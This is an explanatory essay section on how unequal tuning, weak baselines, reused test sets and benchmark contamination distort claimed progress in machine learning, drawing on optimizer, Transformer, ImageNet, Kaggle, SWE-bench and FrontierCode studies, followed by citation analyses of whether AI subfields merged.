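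Suppose a group invents a new optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. As a baseline, the group uses the standard optimizer with settings from a well-known recipe, and the model needs 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text to reach a certain error. The group then tries 20 learning rates for the new optimizer. With the best one, the model needs only 5 billion tokens, so the group reports a twofold speedup.

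A second group tries 20 learning rates for the old optimizer and finds that it also needs only 5 billion tokens. If $T$ is the number of tokens needed, the reported speedup was the product of two factors:

$$\frac{T_{\text{old, untuned}}}{T_{\text{new, tuned}}} = \frac{T_{\text{old, untuned}}}{T_{\text{old, tuned}}} \times \frac{T_{\text{old, tuned}}}{T_{\text{new, tuned}}} = 2 \times 1$$

The whole gain came from tuning, and the new optimizer contributed nothing. Nobody cheated, and every number in the first group's paper was correct.

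Tuning a baseline can realistically double its training speed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined a training recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that several optimizer papers had used for their baselines. By changing only the learning rate, they made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, which matches the speedup many of those papers claimed for their optimizers.

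### Older methods, properly tuned

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) re-tested generative adversarial networks (GANs), which create images by training one network to produce them and another to tell them from real ones. Researchers had published many versions meant to improve on the original. With enough tuning and enough restarts from random starting points, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original. Lucic and colleagues concluded that improvements may come from more compute and tuning rather than from better algorithms.

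Other subfields had the same problem. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 critical papers, collected these examples:

- In text retrieval, which ranks documents by how well they match a query, a method from 2004 that used no neural network was better than every neural method developed up to 2019.
- In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of a simple older technique beat all the newer methods.
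- In metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, new methods had seemed to bring large gains. When researchers gave every method the same underlying network and the same tuning budget, the best methods differed only marginally.

In metric learning, results improved over the years, but most of the gain that researchers credited to new methods came from unequal tuning and from replacing an older image network, GoogLeNet, with the stronger ResNet-50.

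We can't use these examples to estimate what share of all published gains were false. People usually re-run a subfield's experiments because they already suspect a problem, and a review of critical papers will contain a lot of criticism. Testing a long list of proposals in the same way gives a better estimate.

### Changes to the Transformer

The Transformer, a neural network design published in 2017, is the basis of most language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer in one code base. They kept the data and settings the same, matched either parameter count or computation where they could, and tested each version on several language tasks. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve the results.

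The changes that helped were mostly small, such as a better activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input), or they added parameters or slowed the model down. Other helpful changes came from people who had worked in the same code base, which suggests that some gains depended on details of the software. To check for their own mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

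However, keeping the settings fixed, rather than tuning every method equally, can hide real gains, because settings that suit the original Transformer may not suit a modified one. This design does show which changes work without any adjustment, which may matter to a busy engineer.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran the same kind of test on 19 changes, nearly all newer, in a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified model). They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. Only two changes produced improvements that passed a strict statistical test, and each raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by less than one percentage point. One of the two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Five other changes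 made the model significantly worse.

Four more changes improved the score by 0.4 or 0.5 points, too little to pass the strict test. These gains could still be real, and many small gains can add up, as they did in speech recognition. But when Zhao and colleagues combined two of the four changes, the score rose by only 0.2 points, less than with either change alone. That difference is close to the noise, but it is a reason not to simply add up gains from separate papers. Zhao and colleagues, like Narang and colleagues, did not tune each method separately.

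### Optimizers with equal tuning

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, with ten alternatives, most with claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly helped, until no further change did. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of training text. For their largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models.

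None of the alternative optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The advantage shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast. Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of training text needed, but the more complex optimizers can take up to 10% longer per step, so the advantage may almost disappear at that size. The larger models trained with the alternatives were no better on standard language benchmarks than those trained with AdamW.

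Muon, one of the best of the new optimizers, had made training 1.26 times as fast in the NanoGPT speed contest. Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.3 times for models of similar size. The contest result was therefore roughly right for small models, probably because each entrant started from a well-tuned record, but it did not predict the speedup for models ten times as large.

AlgoPerf is a contest designed to make such comparisons fair. Entrants can change the training algorithm but not the model, the data or the hardware. The winner is whoever reaches set targets fastest across a range of tasks, from translation to reconstructing medical scans. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round, which had 18 entries. In one category, every entry got the same small number of tuning attempts, and the winner trained models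 about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline. In the other, which allowed no outside tuning, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports new results for the category without outside tuning. An improved version of the earlier winner came first out of 13 entries. A newer method officially came second, but its chosen settings made it work almost exactly like a well-tuned AdamW. Muon came sixth, but it narrowly missed the targets on many tasks and would have come first if they had been 12% easier. The paper still lists weak baselines among the problems in optimizer research.

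This evidence suggests that optimizers have improved by tens of percent over several years, less than the factor of 2 that many individual papers claimed.

### Gains in mathematical reasoning

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested small language models that researchers had trained further to solve mathematics problems. One popular test, the 2024 AIME, is an American school mathematics competition with only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than 3 points. The same model could also score several points higher or lower depending on random choices it made while writing its answers, and running it on different hardware could change the score by up to 8 points.

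Scores vary so much between runs that reporting only the best result can produce an apparent gain. One popular starting model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If a researcher makes five variants that are no better than the original, runs each once and reports the best score, the expected gain is more than 5 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore ran each model ten times on the AIME tests, using the same software and the best settings for each model. They also used the 2025 questions to see whether gains on the 2024 questions carried over.

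| Model | Further training | 2024 test (%) | 2025 test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting point) | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker | Worked solutions from a larger model | 30.5 | 26.0 |
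| OpenThinker2 | Worked solutions from a larger model | 53.0 | 41.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning worked better on models that, unlike R1-Distill, had not already been trained in reasoning. Training on worked solutions produced real and much larger gains, which came from better training data.

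### Why progress was fast anyway

These re-runs leave a puzzle. In subfield after subfield, many published gains shrank or disappeared, yet AI systems improved enormously over the same years.

Perhaps developers filter out the false gains later, when they choose which changes to adopt. A company about to spend heavily on training a model has good reason to test a published trick first. Narang and colleagues noted that the most widely used Transformers had taken up few of the proposed changes, and that people tend to adopt ideas that help reliably on many tasks. SwiGLU, one of the activation functions that passed their test, was part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline in 2026. Most leading developers had also kept AdamW despite years of papers claiming that other optimizers were twice as fast, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest they were mostly right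 to keep it.

A filter like this can produce fast progress even when most published claims are false. Suppose researchers publish 100 claimed improvements in a year, of which 95 do nothing and 5 each make training 1.1 times as efficient. If developers test all 100 and keep the five that work, and the gains multiply, training becomes $1.1^5 \approx 1.6$ times as efficient in a year.

But the filter also means that each developer has to repeat tests that the original researchers should have done, and some real gains get lost. Wen and colleagues think that poor comparisons have made people distrust new optimizers in general, including those that give a modest speedup. The filter mainly explains why false gains did little harm, and it does not show that the real gains were large enough to explain the speed of AI progress.

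The other answer is that much of the improvement came from something other than the new method. In metric learning it came partly from a stronger image network, in the GAN studies possibly from compute and tuning, and in mathematical reasoning from worked solutions by larger models. An unfair comparison leads researchers to credit the wrong cause, but the new system's score can still be real. In the optimizer example, training did become twice as fast, and the first group was wrong only about the cause.

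This answer fits the sizes of the effects better. At the growth rate that Russell and Norvig cited for the late 2010s, even a real twofold speedup from a new optimizer equaled less than four months of growth in compute. Researchers could therefore be wrong about many improvements of this size without slowing the field much. But "elsewhere" includes better algorithms as well as compute and data. Metric learning, for example, borrowed ResNet-50 from image recognition.

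The two answers are compatible, and both count against the strong form of Russell and Norvig's claim. Researchers shared more code and data and tested more often on common benchmarks. But carefully controlled comparisons were rare in 1990 and still not the norm in 2025, so they can't be the main reason AI progressed so fast. Controlled tests that people ran when deciding whether to adopt a method may have mattered more, but published papers contain little information about those.

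### The case for fast, loose work

Cohen quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two leading builders of AI systems, who thought people understood intelligence so poorly that they would learn most by writing programs and seeing what happened. "Premature mathematization keeps Nature's surprises hidden," they wrote. Cohen replied that a result can surprise only someone who expected something else, and that few system builders had stated any expectations. Only 24 of the 150 papers reported a negative or unexpected result, or followed up on an earlier one.

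Benchmarks later largely answered Cohen's objection. Researchers expect scores near the existing best, so a program that beats it by a wide margin is a surprise even if nobody has a theory of why it works. AlexNet was such a surprise, and its lead was probably too large for its rivals to close by better tuning. Loosely controlled comparisons are good enough for finding effects this large and fail mainly on small ones.

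Careful comparisons also take a lot of computing time. In the first AlgoPerf round, scoring one entry with outside tuning took about 3,500 hours on a machine with eight graphics chips, or nearly five months of continuous running. If researchers had to do this for every new idea, they would test very few. A sensible compromise is to run quick tests on many ideas and then test the few promising ones properly, but this works only if somebody runs the proper tests.

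Small-scale tests can also lead researchers to choose the wrong ideas. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers could change during a training run, between model sizes and with the amount of training text, so a method that does best in a quick test on a small model may not help on a large one. Liao and colleagues point out that crediting the wrong cause for a gain also affects what people work on next. A group that believes a new metric-learning formula caused the gain will try to refine the formula, when a better underlying network would help more.

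Weak comparisons probably do the most damage where no common test exists. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue that weak baselines and selective reporting waste resources when machine learning is used to model physical and biological systems. They propose standard tasks with hidden test data, similar to those DARPA used for speech recognition in the 1980s.

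## Why reused test sets kept giving useful rankings, and where they stop

Even a carefully tuned comparison can mislead if researchers have used the test set too often. Benchmarks speed up progress only if they rank methods correctly, and there is a good statistical reason to doubt that they do. A test score is trustworthy when nobody used the test to design the model. Hardt and Recht write that researchers should ideally keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of a project. In practice, researchers put test sets on the internet, and thousands of teams score their models, adjust them and score them again.

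### How far reuse could distort the scores

Suppose researchers fix $k$ models in advance and score them all on $n$ test examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound: the probability that any measured error rate differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. If we set this probability to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get

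$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 test examples, 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.05$, there is a 95% probability that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. The margin is 1.4 points for one model and only 3.0 for a million, because the number of models appears inside a logarithm.

The formula fails once researchers choose each model after seeing earlier scores. In the worst case the error then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 32 points for the same numbers. Blum and Hardt show how this can happen on a test with yes-or-no answers:

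1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists you kept.

Each of those lists is slightly better than chance on this particular test, purely by luck, and the vote adds up the small advantages. With 1,000 lists and 10,000 questions, the combined list would score roughly 57%, and with 10,000 lists about 71%. On new questions it would still get 50%. (The gain from 1,000 lists is 7 points and not 32 because $\sqrt{k/n}$ leaves out a constant factor.)

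Nobody builds an image classifier this way, but a researcher who tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score is unintentionally doing something similar.

### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

One way to check is to make a new test set and run the old models on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny images in ten categories. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research. The results count only each model's top guess for each image.

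| Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

Most models lost 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and those that swapped places at the top were practically tied.

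Each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas the gains should have shrunk if later models had mostly learned the old set's quirks. But the comparison between older and newer models can reverse when the loss is measured as a proportional rise in errors. AlexNet's error rate rose by 29%, from 43.5% to 56.0%, while the newer PNASNet's rose by 63%, from 17.1% to 27.8%. The preserved ranking is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale.

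Recht and colleagues think the drop came mainly from how people had selected the images. They built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. When they used only the images workers had picked most often for each category, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. When they tried to match how often workers had picked the original images, models scored 12 points lower. That 14-point range is about the gap between the best and worst neural networks since AlexNet.

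If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would be the same, so this kind of overfitting could have gone undetected. Detecting it would require new test data from exactly the same source as the original.

### 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, randomly splits each contest's test set into two parts. The public part supplies the leaderboard scores during the contest, and the private part decides the winner at the end. Contestants can tune their models to the public part but get no feedback from the private one.

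In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Thirty-four of these used simple accuracy as the score, and in 33 of them the public and private scores matched closely. Among the top tenth of submissions, where tuning should do the most harm, the gap was typically less than one point. The gaps were still larger than chance alone would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but not much.

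Most of the exceptions had an obvious fault. One contest drew its test data from only seven people, and another had a public test set of 90 examples. By the formula above, a single model's score on 90 examples can be off by 14 points, even if nobody tuned the model.

Contestants used many kinds of data and methods, so the result isn't limited to image recognition. But it doesn't hold everywhere. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that repeated scoring on the same data did some harm in about 40% of automated searches for good settings.

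### Why test sets lasted so long

Blum and Hardt offered an explanation before anyone had rebuilt ImageNet, while designing a safer leaderboard called the Ladder. If a new submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the Ladder shows the new score. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A contestant therefore learns almost nothing from a failed attempt and can't collect the hundreds of slightly lucky guesses that the voting trick requires.

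Under this rule, the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. When submissions increase from 1,000 to a million, the error becomes about 1.3 times as large, whereas $\sqrt{k}$ grows 32-fold. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often follow the Ladder without knowing it, because they use the test set mainly to check whether they have clearly beaten the record.

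The protection weakens when one contestant has many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Another explanation is that competing models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing a thousand similar models therefore leaves far fewer opportunities for a misleading score by chance than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Taking this similarity into account, they calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to score roughly a million models to within one point, instead of 257,000. The calculation assumes that the models are fixed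 in advance.

Another proposed explanation for why reused test sets kept giving useful rankings is the number of categories. On a yes-or-no test, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but on ImageNet it leaves 999 possibilities. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### Why rankings survive when scores do not

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Researchers broke the rules of statistics, yet benchmarks remained useful. He argues that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, because rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures rarely do, even between similar datasets.

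Recht and colleagues sketch a model of how this could happen. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each model has a skill $s$. The model's accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $\sigma = 1$ and two models with skills of 1 and 0.5. On a test with average difficulty 0, they score 76% and 64%. On a harder test, with average difficulty 0.5, they score 64% and 50%. Both scores have fallen a long way, but the order is the same, and it must be, because the formula gives every model a single skill. The model breaks down if some systems are good at one kind of question and others at another.

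Similar mistakes help here too, because they can let a shared test set measure the difference between two models more precisely than it measures either model's accuracy. Suppose two models score 76% and 75% on the same 10,000 images. If their mistakes were independent, the one-point difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and we couldn't be confident that it was real. If they are both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, and the difference becomes fairly convincing.

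Hardt's group tested the claim about rankings on ImageNot, a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size and number of categories. They took images from a noisy web crawl and chose them only by the surrounding text, with no human checking. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the well-known designs of the ImageNet era, when trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was also the same.

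This is good evidence for one part of the benchmark explanation. Researchers who copied the leaders on ImageNet were mostly copying methods that worked elsewhere. But rankings are less reliable among close competitors. Blum and Hardt compared the top ten entries from a Kaggle contest's public leaderboard on the private data and found that only two of the other nine differed significantly from the leader.

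### What changed with language models

Entrants in the ImageNet contest had the same training images, but language model developers use huge collections of web text, which differ from company to company and may contain the test questions or something close to them. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one has not. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

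Models also do many tasks now, so benchmark designers combine many scores into one ranking. Hardt likens this to an election in which each task is a voter, and it can produce the same paradoxes. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, so A has the better average rank. Now add two weak models that rank below both A and B on those two tasks. On the third task, B comes first, the weak models come next, and A comes last. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this paradox, but then the tasks with the widest spread of scores dominate the result.

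Companies can also choose which results to publish. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and reveal only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good, the luckiest will score about two standard errors above its true level. This is the same problem as using many accounts, except that the leaderboard's rules allowed it.

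Hardt's last worry is about grading. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, developers use other models as judges, which tend to favor themselves. Statistical methods can correct this bias with a few human labels, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

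SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, shows several of these problems at once. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets a report of a real bug and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests from the original project. Each task had been checked by three software developers, and the benchmark became the usual measure of progress in AI programming.

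By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed. In 59.4% of them, OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the problem descriptions. In one task, for example, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the description, so they rejected correct fixes that used any other name.

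Those faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If models can't legitimately solve any of them, the real maximum is about 84%, and the best models were already close to it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier, lower estimate of 5 to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The scores it measured also rose significantly in February 2026, when it improved the software that models use to work on the tasks.

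OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question three leading models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published striking examples of this contamination but did not estimate how much it raised scores.

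A fix can also pass the tests and still be poor work. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, five months after making it. A score of 80% is suspicious if only 70% of the tasks are sound, because the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects'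 histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

AI models got much better at programming over these two years, even though the main public tests of that skill were faulty. As with loosely controlled comparisons, the faults matter most when the leading models are only a few points apart. Developers may also have relied on better tests of their own.

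### FrontierCode, and how the choice of tasks changes the order

Cognition, which sells a programming agent called Devin, published the coding benchmark FrontierCode in June 2026. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the marking criteria, which cover whether the code runs and whether they would accept it. A submission that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In version 1.1, a submission also scores zero if the model looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

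Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger tasks from more projects. The instructions are deliberately incomplete. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug. A good programmer would fix both, and the criteria require this.

| Model | Score on 1.1 (%) | Rank on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 (%) | Rank on 2.0 |
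|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 1 | 45.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 2 | 42.8 | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 3 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 4 | 28.6 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 5 | 26.3 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 6 | 24.3 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 7 | 17.7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 8 | 19.3 | 7 |

Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 24 are in the same order on both versions. Three of the four reversals involve SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which fell from third place to sixth. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further training, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. The further training helped about as much on the new tasks, which suggests that SWE-2 was not overfitted to the older version. It fell in the ranking because Grok, Gemini and Muse Wonder did much better than Kimi K3 on the harder tasks.

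An easy benchmark can hide such differences. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), SWE-2 ranks first of seven models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, with 92.8% against 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% and SWE-2 only 27.3%. SWE-2 ranks fourth when we average all four benchmarks in the announcement, but second when we leave out Terminal-Bench 4. A company can therefore make its model look better without cheating, by choosing which benchmarks to report.

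*The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that MNIST is now saturated, with current methods getting about 99.87% of images right. That leaves 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and making only 11 would not show that a new method is better.

### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raise the more basic objection that no fixed dataset could measure general ability, however large or clean. Any dataset is a limited set of examples that particular people chose for particular reasons. Yet researchers had treated ImageNet as a measure of general progress in vision, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, as a measure of general language understanding. The paper compares these benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly holds everything in the world.

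Rankings on different benchmarks usually agree to a fair extent, which we would not expect if the scores measured little beyond the dataset itself. Better ImageNet models tend to do better on other image datasets. Among the seven models in Cognition's SWE-2 announcement, the rank correlation between any two of the four benchmarks is between 0.54 and 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. That is a small sample of programming tests, and part of the agreement comes from one weak model that ranks last on all four. The evidence from a wider range of tasks is stronger. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in language models' scores across standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

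So benchmarks measure something that models carry from task to task, and a company choosing between two training methods can learn from them. But Raji and colleagues are right that a benchmark's name isn't enough to establish what its score measures. Benchmarks can also agree simply because more training compute improves a model at nearly everything. Ruan and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute within each family of models.

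## Citations and shared architectures: did AI's subfields merge?

One model can do well on many benchmarks partly because researchers in different subfields now train much the same kind of network. In the 1990s, specialists in vision, speech and translation mostly used their own methods. Russell and Norvig saw this separation ending, and the merger might explain some of the speed of AI progress.

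They took the idea partly from McAllester, who traced AI's early isolation to a belief that new ways of representing knowledge in symbols had made much classical theory obsolete. By 1998, he wrote, researchers had come to think that machine learning needed information theory, reasoning under uncertainty needed the mathematics of random processes, and search needed classical optimisation and control theory. Researchers also thought that automated reasoning needed formal methods, which are ways of proving that software or hardware works correctly. McAllester was describing a change of opinion about what researchers ought to do, and he gave no measurements.

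People who say that AI became integrated may mean that vision, language, speech and robotics merged, or that AI moved closer to other disciplines, such as statistics, linguistics and psychology. Either could happen without the other, and whether either one sped up progress is a separate question.

### What language researchers cite

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced 3.1 million citations in about 77,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. The share of these citations that went to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Linguistics lost the most, falling from 60% of the citations outside computer science in 2000 to 27% in 2020, when it received less than 5% of all citations.

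To measure diversity with one number, Wahle and colleagues used the index

$$1 - \sum_f p_f^2,$$

where $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. This is the probability that two citations picked at random go to different fields. If there were only two fields, a 54–46 split would give 0.50 and an 83–17 split 0.28. With 23 fields, the index for language research fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all fields rose by 0.08. (The abstract gives a steeper fall, from 0.58 to 0.31, but this matches the index for citations that language papers receive.)

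The share of language papers' citations that go to other language papers also rose, from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. Part of the rise comes from the field's growth, since there was little language research to cite in 1980. The share reached the average for other fields only in 2022, so by this measure language research is now about as inward-looking as they are.

Mathematics gained much of what linguistics lost, a shift in the direction McAllester wanted, but it still received only 2.8% of all citations in the study. Researchers may learn their mathematics from machine learning papers, which a count of direct citations would miss.

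Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *evolution of AI*, report that AI researchers also relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science, and that the social sciences did not keep up with the growing volume of AI research. Frank, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, adds that influence within AI became less diverse as company laboratories overtook universities as the field's hubs.

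Influence in the other direction did not always widen either. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) measured how widely each paper was cited across neuroscience. AI-related papers were cited much less widely across the field between 2014 and 2016, when deep learning was spreading quickly through the sciences.

### Do the subfields cite each other?

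The evidence on whether AI's subfields merged is mixed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mapped 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, placing papers on similar topics close together. In the 2000s the subfields formed separate patches with clear borders. After 2010 they moved closer together around machine learning, and by 2020–2024 the borders had blurred.

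The map probably exaggerates the change, because the number of papers grew very quickly after 2015 and a map with many more dots looks fuller even if the topics stay where they were. Li and colleagues also conclude that AI came to draw more on outside disciplines, which seems to contradict Wahle and colleagues. But Li and colleagues use narrow subject labels, so they can count a link between two branches of computer science as a link between disciplines.

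A direct count of citations shows much less merging. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, collected 32,559 papers on language, machine learning and vision from 2015 to 2024 and checked which of them cited each other. In 2022–2024, vision papers cited other vision papers 2.12 times as often as they would have by choosing from the collection at random. Since vision papers make up 30% of the collection, about 64% of their citations stayed within vision, while 32% went to machine learning and only about 5% to language. Language papers cited their own field even more, at about 82%. Muntakim and colleagues found the same general pattern in every period since 2015.

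The machine learning papers in the count all came from one conference, NeurIPS, so it leaves out some work that other subfields use heavily. A bigger problem is that every citation counts equally. A vision researcher who builds a system entirely on a design from language research may cite that design once and cite thirty vision papers for comparison. Citation counts show which communities researchers belong to, but they are a poor measure of whether those communities use the same methods.

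Paper topics are a better indication of whether the subfields merged. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the leading topics at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, were all specific to vision until 2022. From 2023, many papers combined vision with language, and "large language models" became one of the conference's ten most common topics.

### Datasets that move between tasks

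Researchers can also share datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a 2021 study by Koch, Denton and colleagues, looked at 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, on a website that catalogues machine learning papers and their data. In the median task, 58% of dataset use was of datasets created for other tasks. The figure was 72% in vision but only 27% in language. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7% of papers tested their systems on data made for that task.

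Dataset use also became more concentrated. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. By 2020 the median was 0.60, and datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

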